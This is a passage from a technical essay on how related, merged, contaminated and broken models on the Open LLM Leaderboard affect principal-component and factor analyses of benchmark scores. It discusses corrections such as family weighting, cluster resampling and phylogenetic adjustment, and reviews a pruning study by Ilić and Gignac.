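Merging also makes related models more similar. The fine-tunes *W* + *b* and *W* + *c* differ by *b* − *c*. Averaging the weights of each with those of a third, popular model, *W* + *a*, produces two merges that differ by only (*b* − *c*) / 2. Scores do not change in strict proportion to weights, but models with very similar weights usually have similar scores. Merging with a few popular models can therefore produce many near-duplicates.

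A second round of merging makes the family tree ambiguous. Averaging the two merges gives

*W* + *a*/2 + *b*/4 + *c*/4

Someone else could merge *W* + *b* with *W* + *c* first, then average the result with *W* + *a*, and get exactly the same weights. The finished model therefore has two possible histories, and it is impossible to tell from the weights alone which is true.

Hugging Face gave this difficulty as its reason for hiding merges by default. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, the user gate369, whose merges had reached first place several times, complained that merges were hidden along with flagged and deleted models. The leaderboard team replied that an ordinary fine-tune has only two stages of training data, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuning. With merges, the team was dealing with "merges of merges of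 merges of deleted models" and could hardly tell what data had gone into them. It also often saw merges of several models fine-tuned on almost the same dataset. In the notation above, *a* and *b* are then nearly equal, and the merge is close to a copy of either parent.

Enough entries descend from deleted models that Hardy and colleagues accounted for this when they grouped entries by origin. They recorded whether each entry was still available on the site and whether a base model it descended from had been removed.

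### How similar relatives' scores are

The more fine-tuning changes a model's scores, the less it matters that models share a base. The size of this change can be estimated from the results of Jin and colleagues. They list the scores of four base models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B), the average leaderboard scores of each base's chat versions, and the scores of a copy of each base that they lightly fine-tuned themselves. The table below gives the average absolute differences calculated from those figures, in percentage points of raw score.

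| Models compared | IFEval | Average of the other five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| A base and its lightly fine-tuned copy | 30 | 1.7 |
| A base and the average of its chat versions | 39 | 4.8 |
| Two different bases | 15 | 8.1 |

On the five benchmarks other than IFEval, the lightly fine-tuned copies were about one-fifth as far from their own base as the bases were from one another. The chat versions were more than half as far. Much of that distance comes from the Qwen2.5-14B chat versions, which averaged 55% on MATH Level 5, compared with 29% for their base.

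On IFEval, a base model's score differs more from those of its own chat versions than from that of an unrelated base model, because the benchmark favours chat models. Models in the same family therefore score similarly on most of the benchmarks but not all, and it would be wrong to treat a family as one model copied many times.

These are rough figures from only four bases, and the chat scores are averages, which hide differences between individual models. All four bases have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The full leaderboard also contains much smaller and larger models, so two unrelated entries picked at random would probably differ by more than 8 points.

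Jin and colleagues also tested whether relatives help to predict missing scores. They hid some of the scores of models derived from Qwen2.5-14B and filled the gaps with matrix completion, which looks for a few patterns that could have produced the visible scores. They hid about 80% of the scores at random in one test, and scores on only four of the six benchmarks in another. The reconstruction was clearly more accurate when it used only the 332 relatives than when it used the whole leaderboard, which has almost fourteen times as many rows. The relatives must therefore share a pattern of scores that the other entries obscure.

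### Entries trained on the test questions

The leaderboard's questions were public, so a fine-tuning dataset could contain them by accident or by design. When Hugging Face replaced version 1, it said it had found questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA in some datasets. It is much harder to say how many entries were affected. Counting flagged models is unreliable because the leaderboard also flagged models for other reasons. Hugging Face's record of changes to the leaderboard's code includes the note "Incorrectly tagged merges are now flagged". Another change, Habib's *flag model*, shows part of the list of flagged models. Two of the three visible names contain "merge" or "merged", and all three link to the same public discussion. Removing flagged entries therefore removes some uncontaminated models that were mislabelled and leaves in any contaminated model that nobody reported.

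Some users suspected merges in particular. In the discussion that gate369 started, Phil337 compared a fine-tune of Mistral-7B that scored 66.7 with merges that scored about 76 but seemed no better in use. The much larger Mixtral and a fine-tune of Yi-34B, also a much larger model, scored below 76 too, though Phil337 considered them clearly superior to anything built on Mistral-7B. Phil337 theorized that every model has a little contamination and that merging models adds it together.

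A merge averages its parents, so "adds up" is not quite right. If only one parent has trained on leaked questions, an equal merge halves the change that this training made. If both have trained on the same questions, the merge keeps all of the change they share and dilutes their other changes. If they have trained on different questions, the merge may gain a little from each. A simpler explanation is that merging takes no training, so a user can make dozens of merges and submit the one with the best scores, which will partly reflect luck. Phil337's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it rests on one user's impression of which models are better.

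Jin and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the effect of such training, because they did it on purpose. They fine-tuned each of the four base models on IFEval's own prompts for three passes through the data, using answers written by GPT-4 because IFEval has no reference answers.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Changes on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | −1 to +3 |
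| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | −1 to +5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | −4 to +3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | −3 to −1 |

The training raised scores on one benchmark by 17 to 47 points and barely changed the others. The largest gain on another benchmark was 5 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. But not all of the gain on IFEval is cheating, because any training in following instructions seems to raise that score a great deal. The ordinary chat versions of these base models averaged between 53 and 82 on it.

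When Jin and colleagues trained on BBH questions instead, scores on those same questions barely improved. They suspect that BBH scores depend more on the computing power used to pretrain the base model, and that fine-tuning can't easily make up for a lack of it. The effect of leaked questions therefore seems to depend heavily on the benchmark.

If contamination mostly raises scores on one benchmark at a time, it should weaken the correlations between benchmarks and so reduce the PC1 share. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.7, and leaked questions increase the variance of one by half, independently of the models' other scores. The correlation falls to 0.7 / √1.5, or about 0.57. Training a model on questions from all six benchmarks could have the opposite effect, because several of its scores might rise together and make it look more capable in general.

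Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions, for example by training it on many similar problems in the same format. Jin and colleagues say that Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt earlier argued that this became more common after November 2023. It may raise scores on several benchmarks that share a format, and the absence of test questions from the training data would make it very hard to flag.

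## How related models change the first component's share

An entry's score on a benchmark is its family's average plus the entry's difference from that average. The correlation between two benchmarks therefore depends on whether families that do well on one also do well on the other, and on whether fine-tuning and merging move both scores in the same direction. Family sizes determine how much each factor counts, so adding related models can raise the first component's share, lower it or leave it unchanged.

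### Splitting the covariance by family

Suppose that family *k* holds a fraction *w*ₖ of all entries. The covariance of two benchmarks is the average product of each entry's distances from the two overall averages. Each distance has two parts, one from the overall average to the family's average and one from there to the entry. Multiplying out gives four terms. The two mixed terms vanish, because distances from a family's own average add up to zero within that family. This leaves

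covariance = sum of *w*ₖ*c*ₖ + sum of *w*ₖ*d*ₖ*e*ₖ

where *c*ₖ is the covariance of the two benchmarks inside family *k*, and *d*ₖ and *e*ₖ are the distances of the family's average from the overall average on the first and the second benchmark. The first sum is the within-family covariance and the second is the between-family covariance. With the same benchmark in both places, the formula splits a variance. (It divides by the number of entries rather than by one less, which rescales the whole matrix and doesn't affect the share.)

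A family's size affects the formula only through its weight, so copying every model the same number of times doesn't change the PC1 share, but copying only some of them does. The five invented models A to E from the introduction to the method had a PC1 share of 74% on standardised scores, and that share changes a lot when one of them has ten rows.

| Rows in the table | Mathematics and common sense | Mathematics and truthfulness | Common sense and truthfulness | PC1 share |
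|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each model | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Ten for each model | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Ten for E, one for each of the others | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Ten for D, one for each of the others | 0.67 | 0.44 | −0.14 | 58% |

Model E has the best mathematics and truthfulness scores and the second-best common-sense score, so copying it contrasts one strong model with four weaker ones. Model D has the best common-sense score but the second-lowest truthfulness score, and copying it gives this unusual combination far more weight.

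If the members of each family barely differ, there is almost no within-family covariance. The table then amounts to one point per family, and *K* points span at most *K* − 1 dimensions: two points define a line and three a plane. With two such families, the first component accounts for nearly all the variance on any set of tests, even if the tests require completely unrelated skills. (For standardised scores, the two families must also differ clearly on every test. Where they tie, standardising magnifies the small differences inside the families.)

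Scores vary within real model families, but a gap between families can still give PC1 a large share. Suppose one of two equal-sized families averages 20 points higher than the other on each of six benchmarks, and that scores within each family have a standard deviation of 5 and no correlation. A group that makes up a fraction *w* of the entries and lies *d* points from the rest on two benchmarks adds *w*(1 − *w*)*d*² to their variances and their covariance. Here that term is 100, and the variance within families is 25, so every pair of benchmarks correlates at 100 / 125, or 0.8, and the PC1 share is 83%. If one family has 90% of the entries, the added term falls to 36, the correlation to 0.59 and the share to 66%.

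The leaderboard has too many families for the *K* − 1 limit to matter with six benchmarks. But small families have little weight, so the limit can come close to mattering when most entries come from a few families.

### Broken models raise the share

Some entries may fail at everything, for example because a merge produced gibberish or someone uploaded damaged files. Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated among working models, each with a standard deviation of 10, and 20% of the entries are broken models that all score 40 points below the working models' average on both benchmarks.

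| Part | Working | Variance of each benchmark | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within groups | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Between groups | 0.2 × 0.8 × 40² | 256 | 256 |
| Total | | 336 | 256 |

The correlation is 256 / 336, or 0.76, and the PC1 share rises from 50% to 88%, even though the two benchmarks are still uncorrelated among the working models. The first component mainly separates models that work from models that don't. That difference is real, but finding it adds little to what is known about ability.

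Even a few broken models can raise the first component's share. If they make up only 5% of the entries, the correlation between scores is still 0.44 and the share is 72%. Replacing scores with ranks reduces this effect somewhat, because it limits how far a broken model can be from the others. With 20% broken models, the correlation between ranks is about 0.48.

A fault that affects only one benchmark, such as the scoring error on GSM8K, lowers the PC1 share for the same reason that leaked questions on a single benchmark do. For example, two benchmarks that each have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.7 give a PC1 share of 85%. If a random fifth of the entries lose 40 points on one of them, the correlation falls to 0.37 and the share to 69%.

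### Fine-tuning can lower the share

Suppose that family averages on two benchmarks have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.9. Fine-tuning shifts each entry away from its family's average. The shifts are independent of the family, have a standard deviation of 5 and correlate at −0.5, as they might if training a model to follow instructions made it worse at mathematics.

| Part | Variance of each benchmark | Covariance | Correlation |
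|---|---|---|---|
| Between families | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Within families | 25 | −12.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 125 | 77.5 | 0.62 |

An analyst who looked only at family averages would find a PC1 share of 95%. On the full table it is 81%.

The same result follows from a simple rule. Let ρ be the fraction of a benchmark's variance that lies between families, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. If it is the same for both benchmarks, then

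total correlation = ρ × between-family correlation + (1 − ρ) × within-family correlation

Here ρ is 100 / 125, or 0.8, and the rule gives a total correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62. Fine-tuning lowers the total correlation whenever its shifts correlate less strongly than the family averages do, even if it doesn't trade one skill for another. If the shifts were uncorrelated, the total would still fall from 0.9 to 0.72. If they also correlated at 0.9, fine-tuning wouldn't change the first component's share, however many fine-tunes users submitted.

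### Merges

Merges need separate treatment because their scores depend on more than one parent. Suppose a merge scores exactly midway between two parents picked at random from the whole table. The average of two independent values has half the variance of one, and the same holds for covariances. If half the entries are such merges, every variance and covariance in the table is 75% of what it would otherwise be. Because they all shrink by the same factor, the correlations, the component's weights and the PC1 share don't change.

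Most successful merges combine models from the same family. Both parents then share the family's average, so merging halves only the variance of their individual shifts from it. In the fine-tuning example, replacing every entry with a merge of two relatives reduces the within-family variance from 25 to 12.5 and the within-family covariance from −12.5 to −6.25. This brings the results closer to those for the family averages alone, raising the total correlation from 0.62 to 0.74 and the PC1 share from 81% to 87%.

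Merges that beat both parents form a higher-scoring group, which can raise the first component's share. Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 10, and half the entries are merges that score 10 points above the average of two random parents on both benchmarks. Averaging the parents lowers each benchmark's variance from 100 to 75, and the gain then adds 25 to each variance and to the covariance. The correlation becomes 0.25, and the first component's share is 63% instead of 50%. Broken models have a similar effect because they form a lower-scoring group. If users try many merges and submit those with the best average, the gain will probably spread over several benchmarks, and the share should rise. A gain on only one benchmark would lower it.

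### A share can be right and still look too precise

Related models do not always bias the first component's share. The same problem arises in household surveys, where interviewers question several people in each district and neighbours tend to resemble one another. Skinner (1982), in *Multivariate Analysis of Sample Survey Data*, found that the eigenvalues from a principal-component analysis of such clustered data are approximately unbiased in large samples if the distribution of the values doesn't depend on the size of the cluster.

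The largest model families on the leaderboard are probably not a random selection, because users prefer to fine-tune base models that already score well and are small enough to run cheaply. This could bias the first component's share. Even if the share were unbiased, the clusters of related models would make it less certain than a share estimated from the same number of unrelated models.

The standard measure of this loss is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. For the average score on a benchmark, with *m* entries in each family, it is

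design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of entries divided by the design effect. If the 4,576 entries in version 2 came in families of 100 with ρ = 0.8, the design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2. The entries would then carry as much information about the average as roughly 57 independent models (4,576 / 80.2).

This example would have about 46 families, so an effective sample size of 57 is barely more than one independent model per family. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit in medical data, where the effective sample size approaches the number of practices if the patients in each practice are very alike. Adding fine-tunes to existing families therefore barely increases it. If users doubled every family to 200 entries, the leaderboard would have 9,152 rows, but the effective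 sample size would still be about 57.

The figure also differs between benchmarks. Chat and base models from the same family can score very differently on IFEval, so ρ is probably much lower there than on the other benchmarks. With ρ = 0.2, the same table would be equivalent to about 220 independent models.

Real families also differ in size, and large ones distort the first component's share disproportionately. For unequal families, *m* should be the average family size across entries, which weights each family by its size. A family of 190 and a family of 10 have an ordinary average of 100, but the average across entries is 181. The 332 relatives of Qwen2.5-14B would therefore raise *m* by more than they would raise the ordinary average.

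For an eigenvalue, Skinner derived a similar factor,

1 + (*m* − 1)τ²

where τ is the fraction of the variance along that component that lies between clusters. His derivation assumes normally distributed scores and the same spread inside every cluster. Because τ is less than one, squaring it makes it smaller, which gives some support to a conjecture from 1963 that Skinner quotes. Two survey researchers, Morgan and Sonquist, had suspected that clustering matters less in more multivariate analyses.

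A long list of related models adds little precision to the eigenvalue of PC1, the component that attracts most of the attention, if families differ mostly along it. In the fine-tuning example, 94% of the variance along the first component lies between families, compared with 80% of the variance in each benchmark. With families of 100, the estimate of the first eigenvalue from the 4,576 entries would be about as precise as one from 52 independent models. Only 21% of the variance along the second component lies between families, so the estimate of its eigenvalue would be about as precise as one from 850 independent models.

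### Confidence intervals and parallel analysis

Treating the rows as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. In the fine-tuning example, the PC1 share is 81%, and its 95% interval would run from about 80% to 82% if the 4,576 entries were independent. Applying Skinner's factor widens the interval to about 75% to 87%. With the narrower interval, two leaderboards with shares of 79% and 84% could look clearly different, even though the families alone could easily produce that gap by chance.

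Parallel analysis is too lenient in the same way because its random rows are independent. For six unrelated benchmarks, the first random eigenvalue averages about 1.05 with 4,576 rows and nearly 1.5 with 57. An observed first eigenvalue of 4.5 passes either way. The row count matters more for the second component, where the random eigenvalue is about 1.03 with 4,576 rows and about 1.2 with 57. An observed second eigenvalue of 1.1 would therefore count as a real dimension if the random tables had 4,576 rows, but as noise if they had 57.

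In an extreme case, even the first component can be spurious. If six benchmarks are unrelated and the leaderboard consists of ten models, each copied 457 times, the correlations are based on only ten distinct cases. Such correlations are often 0.3 or more by chance, and the first eigenvalue will typically be above 2. Ordinary parallel analysis would compare this with 1.05 and accept the component. An analyst can avoid this error by building the random tables with the same families as the real one. For each benchmark separately, the analyst draws one random number per family with variance ρ and another per entry with variance 1 − ρ, then adds them. This keeps the random benchmarks unrelated while giving entries in the same family correlated scores.

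Skinner was less sure about factor analysis, because his argument requires large clusters. He conjectured that clustering should barely affect the loadings if members of a cluster resemble one another only in the common factors, though it would make the estimated variance of those factors less certain. The condition about common factors is also doubtful on the leaderboard, because fine-tunes trained on the same leaked questions resemble one another in the residual of a single benchmark, which his simplified model rules out.

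### Giving each family one entry or one vote

The most direct remedy is to keep one entry from each family, but the result depends on which entry the analyst keeps. A randomly chosen member's scores include its own fine-tuning shift, so in the fine-tuning example, a table of random members would have an expected PC1 share of about 81%, the same as the full table. If the analyst keeps the base model, or replaces the family with its average, the shifts disappear and the share is about 95%. Two researchers who each keep one entry per family could therefore report shares that differ by about 14 points.

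Keeping one randomly chosen model from each family discards most of the data. With 46 entries left, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.15. Repeating the selection many times and averaging the results removes the effect of which models were picked, but the number of families still limits the precision.

Weighting does the same job with all the entries:

1. Assign every entry to a family.
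2. Give each entry a weight of 1 / (number of families × number of entries in its family), so that every family has the same total weight.
3. Run the principal component analysis as usual, but use weighted averages both for the benchmark scores and for the products that make up the covariances.

In the table with ten rows for model E, weighting gives each of those rows a tenth of the weight of any other row, and the PC1 share returns to 74%. Weighting also reduces the influence of broken models if they are all related. If the broken fifth of the entries in the earlier example all belonged to one of 50 families, weighting would reduce the PC1 share from 88% to 62%.

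Weighting by family is much less helpful when an entry's base model is unknown. Jin and colleagues could not trace 1,216 entries to a base model. If the other 3,360 entries formed 50 families, treating every untraced entry as its own family would give the untraced entries 96% of the total weight, while treating them all as one family would give them 2%. Neither choice is sensible, and an analyst should at least report how much the first component's share changes between the two.

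Survey designers choose the probability of selecting each case, so statisticians can use weights to undo the effect of that choice. Skinner, Holmes and Smith (1986), in *The effect of sample design on principal component analysis*, studied samples whose selection depends on known characteristics, as when a survey includes more people from one group than from another. They derived approximations for the bias of the ordinary eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and of alternatives that weight each case by its probability of selection or use maximum likelihood, and checked these approximations in a simulation. A leaderboard has no such probabilities, because nobody drew its entries from a list of possible language models. Giving each family equal weight is therefore a decision about what to describe. It suits a question about base models, but keeping the original weights is reasonable for studying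 how the models people submit differ.

### Resampling families and leaving them out

Resampling whole families doesn't change the estimated PC1 share, but it gives a more accurate interval around it. If the leaderboard has 46 families, the analyst draws 46 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes every member of the family. The analyst computes the PC1 share of the new table, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples individual models, gives too narrow an interval because nearly every large family appears in every sample in almost its original proportion.

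Hardy and colleagues bootstrapped their factor models by repeatedly drawing small sets of questions from each benchmark. This shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions, but not how much they depend on the choice of language models. Elsewhere in the study, they account for relationships among entries by including each entry's origin in the statistical model.

Leaving out one family at a time shows which families matter. The analyst removes a family, recomputes the share from the remaining entries, puts the family back and moves on to the next. If the share barely changes whichever family is missing, no single family is responsible for it. In the example with the broken models, removing them would immediately bring the share down from 88% to 50%. The *K* results also give a standard error, known as the jackknife:

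standard error = √[(*K* − 1) / *K* × sum of squared distances of the *K* shares from their average]

This check can miss a problem shared by many families. If every family contained a few broken merges, the share would be too high whichever family the analyst left out. Both methods also become unreliable when one or two families make up much of the table, because the results then depend mainly on whether those families are included.

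### Adjusting for descent

A list of families treats two fine-tunes of the same base as equally related whether they are nearly identical or far apart. Evolutionary biologists have a method that uses the degree of relationship, because species, like models, inherit many of their traits. Revell (2009), in *Size-Correction and Principal Components for Interspecific Comparative Studies*, describes a version of principal component analysis for this purpose. With models in place of species, it has four steps:

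1. Build a square matrix *C* with a row and a column for every model. The value for two models is the length of the history they share, from the root of the family tree to their last common ancestor. The value for a model with itself is its whole distance from the root.
2. Compute an average for each benchmark that allows for relatedness, *a* = (1ᵀ*C*⁻¹1)⁻¹1ᵀ*C*⁻¹*x*, where *x* is the column of scores and 1 is a column of ones.
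3. Subtract these averages from the scores to get a table *Y*, and compute the covariance matrix *Y*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*Y* / (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models.
4. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this matrix, or of the correlations derived from it.

The inverse of *C* reduces the influence of close relatives on the average. For example, if two models share 80% of their history and a third is unrelated to them, each relative counts for 26% of the adjusted average and the third model for 47%, compared with 33% each in an ordinary average. If the two relatives shared their entire history, *C* would have no inverse, and the analyst would have to remove one of them.

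Revell tested the method on 20,000 simulated family trees of 100 species with four traits. It recovered the true components better than ordinary principal component analysis, with the greatest improvement in the weights. He also simulated traits that depended on body size but were otherwise unrelated. After he removed the effect of size with an ordinary regression, tests at the 5% level gave false positives in 8.9% of cases, compared with 5.2% when the regression accounted for shared descent. An analyst who removes the effect of parameter count from benchmark scores and then looks for a general ability in what remains could find false relationships for the same reason.

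The adjustment assumes that traits drift at random, at a constant rate and with the same pattern of correlations on every branch of the tree. *Comparative analysis of principal components can be misleading* (Uyeda, Caetano and Pennell, 2015) simulated 20 traits in 50 species, with and without this kind of drift. The first components from ordinary principal component analysis tended to emphasise the oldest splits in the tree. The adjusted version avoided this when the traits drifted at random, but it produced similar distortions when they evolved in another way. In the ordinary analysis, the distortion faded as the first component explained more of the variance, which is somewhat reassuring for a leaderboard with a PC1 share of 80%.

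Adjusting for relatedness sometimes makes almost no difference to the scores. In *Complementarity in Allen's and Bergmann's rules among birds*, a study of bill size, the first component's scores with and without the adjustment correlated at 0.999 across 6,974 cases. But this is little evidence of how the adjustment affects the first component's share, because when measurements all correlate strongly, any two sums of them with positive weights will rank the cases in nearly the same order.

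Language models violate the assumption of a single pattern of change more clearly than most species do, because pretraining and fine-tuning are such different processes. In the fine-tuning example, 46 families of 100 models give 45 independent differences between families and 4,554 within them. The adjusted analysis divides each difference by its expected size and then counts them all equally, so the within-family differences make up 99% of the evidence. The correlation between the two benchmarks changes from 0.62 to about −0.49. PC1 still has a share of 74%, but it is now one benchmark minus the other. This correctly describes the effect of fine-tuning in the example, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it for a comparison of base models.

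Revell mentions that the analyst can weaken the adjustment by multiplying the shared histories in *C* by a number between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. At 0, the method becomes ordinary principal component analysis. The scaling corrects for relatives that resemble one another less than expected from their shared history, but it still assumes the same pattern of correlations for every kind of training.

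A merged model has two parents, so it doesn't fit on a tree that gives each model only one. Its relatedness to any other model can instead be the average of its parents' relatedness to that model, much as breeders calculate kinship from a pedigree. This requires knowing the parents, and that information may no longer exist if the parents have been deleted.

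## Removing similar models and measuring again

One way to find out how much related models affect the results is to remove some of them and repeat the analysis. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did this in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, published in *Intelligence*. Ilić had analysed the whole leaderboard the year before. The two researchers expected critics to object that many entries were too similar to count as separate cases, and that this might inflate the correlations between tests.

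### From 3,862 entries to 591

They downloaded the scores in March 2024, when version 1 was still running, and made three smaller samples.

| Stage | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Download of 8 March 2024 | – | 3,862 |
| Clustering | 1,182 | 2,680 |
| Withdrawn models and one repeated name | 265 | 2,415 |
| From the 2,415: judgement of names and sizes | 816 | 1,599 |
| From the 2,415: edit distance between names | 1,824 | 591 |

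The clustering program was DBSCAN, short for density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise. It finds groups of points that lie close together, and the analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of points. It works as follows:

1. For each point, it counts the points within the radius, normally including the point itself.
2. If the count reaches the minimum, it marks the point as a core point.
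3. It puts core points that lie within the radius of one another into the same cluster, and adds any other point that lies within the radius of a core point.
4. It labels everything else as noise.

Ilić and Gignac set the radius at 0.33 and the minimum at two, so a single close neighbour was enough to form a cluster. If model A is close to B and B is close to C, all three end up in the same cluster even if A and C are quite different. The models labelled "noise" are those with no close neighbour, which are the ones an analyst removing similar models most wants to keep.

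They chose these settings by checking how the program sorted groups of models that were slight variations of one another. They do not name the variables used to compute the distance, so the radius is hard to interpret. If the variables were standardised scores on 12 tests, a radius of 0.33 would allow a typical difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or two percentage points, per test. If they were raw percentages, it would allow only a tenth of a point per test and catch little besides exact copies.

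If there is a strong general ability, clustering on scores would also discard some unrelated models. Two models with the same amount of that ability would score alike on every test, so the program would treat one as a copy of the other.

Ilić and Gignac next dropped 264 models because they had disappeared from Hugging Face's site within three months of the download, not because they resembled other models. They also dropped one of two entries whose names differed only in capital letters. Users may be more likely to delete their worse models, so this step could have tilted the sample towards good ones. Kearns lists survivorship of this kind among his reasons for doubting that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Commercial developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes so quickly that a factor found one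 year may not reappear the next.

For the sample of 1,599, Ilić and Gignac judged by eye how distinct each model was, based on its name and number of parameters. They looked for clues such as version numbers, fine-tuning methods and signs of merging.

For the sample of 591, they compared model names by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. They counted two models as too similar if both had the same number of parameters and their names were within 20 edits of each other.

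### Results for the 591 models

The paper reports the smallest sample in full. Ilić and Gignac assembled 12 tests from the leaderboard's questions. Three were HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K, and the other nine came from MMLU subjects. They chose the tests to represent four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields.

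All 66 correlations between tests were positive. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, compared with an average of about 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests.

Ilić and Gignac did not, however, find the four abilities they had predicted. When they fitted a model with four factors and a general factor above them, two of the four had negative variances, which is impossible. A single factor fitted poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.81, below their minimum of 0.95. Two factors reached 0.87, but HellaSwag then had a loading of 1.07, a sign that the solution was unstable.

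They settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor for all 12 tests and a narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests. They also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what these factors explained. The model fitted well, with a fit index of 0.977, and its general factor accounted for 65.6% of the total variance. The good fit is somewhat less convincing because they built the model after seeing the others fail on the same data and took one of the three pairs from the software's list of suggested improvements.

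The published correlations help explain why no separate mathematical factor appeared. The five mathematics tests correlate at 0.64 on average with one another, and also at 0.64 with the seven other tests. Correcting for the noise in short tests, using the published reliabilities, raises the two figures only to about 0.75 and 0.71. As Kearns explains, if mathematics tests don't correlate more with one another than with tests of history, a researcher has no grounds for treating mathematical ability as separate from performance on benchmarks in general.

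The lowest of the 66 correlations, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics subject that Ilić and Gignac had assigned to different abilities. Oddly, each set correlates at more than 0.5 with European history. Correcting for reliability raises the correlation between the two sets only to 0.44. Some of the mathematics tests therefore seem to measure something specific to their 30 to 50 questions, so conclusions about the finer structure of ability should probably not rest on them.

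Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94, which means that the general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in models' total scores across all the tests. They note that this is higher than the values for people, which are usually in the middle to high 0.80s.

But an omega hierarchical of 0.94 is too high to fit their other figures, at least if every test is standardised and counts equally. The variance of the total of the 12 tests is the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix, which is 12 + 132 × 0.73, or about 108. The squared general loadings add up to 7.87, so the square of the loadings' sum can be at most 12 × 7.87, or 94.4. Omega hierarchical is the square of the loadings' sum divided by the variance of the total, so it is at most 0.87. That is still a strong general factor, but by this measure it is no stronger than the one in people.

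Across the 577 models with a known size below 180 billion parameters, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count. A straight line therefore explains about 29% of the variance in the factor, and a flexible curve explains about 6 percentage points more. Most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters. Ilić's correlation for the unpruned 2023 leaderboard was 0.48, so there is no sign that near-duplicates produced the link with size.

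### Why the share fell from 85% to 66%

In Ilić's first analysis, the general factor accounted for 85.4% of the variance in 1,232 entries. In the pruned sample, it accounted for 65.6%. The method and the tests also changed between the two analyses, so the 20-point drop does not measure how much related models had inflated the share.

The difference in method accounts for about half of the gap. The first unrotated factor in Ilić's 2023 analysis included variance that the bifactor model assigns to the narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The PC1 share for the 591 models is a fairer comparison. With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the equal-correlation formula gives a share of (1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12, or 75%, and the full table of published correlations gives 76%.

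This leaves a gap of nine points, which differences in the tests could easily explain. In 2023 nearly all the tests were MMLU subjects. In 2024 five of the 12 were mathematics tests, and four of those had only about 30 to 50 questions each. The published correlations are enough to compute the PC1 share for a subset of the tests on the same models.

| Models | Tests | Quantity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
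| 1,232, unpruned (2023) | About 22 subtests, mostly MMLU | First unrotated factor | 85.4% |
| 591, pruned | All 12 | Bifactor general factor | 65.6% |
| 591, pruned | All 12 | PC1 | 76% |
| 591, pruned | The seven that are not mathematical | PC1 | 93% |
| 591, pruned | The five mathematics tests | PC1 | 71% |

Changing the tests moves the share by 22 points in a single sample of models. On the seven tests that most resemble those of 2023, the pruned sample has a higher share than the unpruned one had. Comparing the two studies doesn't establish whether pruning raises or lowers the share, because the tests are still not the same and the leaderboard had three times as many entries by March 2024.

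### What the agreement between samples can show

Comparing the three 2024 samples helps show the effect of pruning, because all the models took the same 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac found highly similar results for 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so they put the details of the larger two samples in a supplement. If the high correlations had come from many models with nearly the same name, deleting three-quarters of the entries should have changed them. The similarity is evidence that the general factor doesn't depend on the most obvious variants.

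This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate samples would provide, because both smaller samples are subsets of the 2,415 and some agreement was inevitable. All three samples also came after DBSCAN had removed the closest copies, which made up 31% of the leaderboard. The paper has no results for the original 3,862 models, so the effect of that removal is unknown.

Pruning can also leave the results unchanged because it keeps the mix of families the same. If one base model had 600 descendants among the 2,415 entries and 147 among the 591 left after pruning, it would make up about 25% of both samples and influence both equally. A rule based on names rather than descent could easily have a similar effect. It probably thins out big families somewhat more than small ones, because popular sizes have more entries that can collide with one another. The size of this difference would be easy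 to report if each entry's base model were known.

Ilić and Gignac, like the critics they are answering, assume that related models inflate the correlations. As the earlier arithmetic showed, fine-tunes can also lower them when training improves one skill and not another. If the average correlation stays stable after pruning, related models may have no effect, or pruning may have removed some models that raised the correlations and some that lowered them.

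Other researchers have run checks on this leaderboard that come close to removing similar models and measuring again. Kipnis and colleagues kept one model per user but compared only the distribution of scores on each benchmark. Smola left out whole model families but measured only how well he could predict their scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) applied factor models to both versions of the leaderboard, mainly to rank language models by factor scores instead of plain averages.

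Federiakin gives a useful standard for such studies. Before psychologists claim that a test measures an ability, they are supposed to rule out other explanations for the differences in scores, including group differences unrelated to the ability. On this leaderboard, common descent among models is an obvious alternative explanation. Ruling it out would require a sample in which the analyst has deliberately varied descent.

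### Different names, same base

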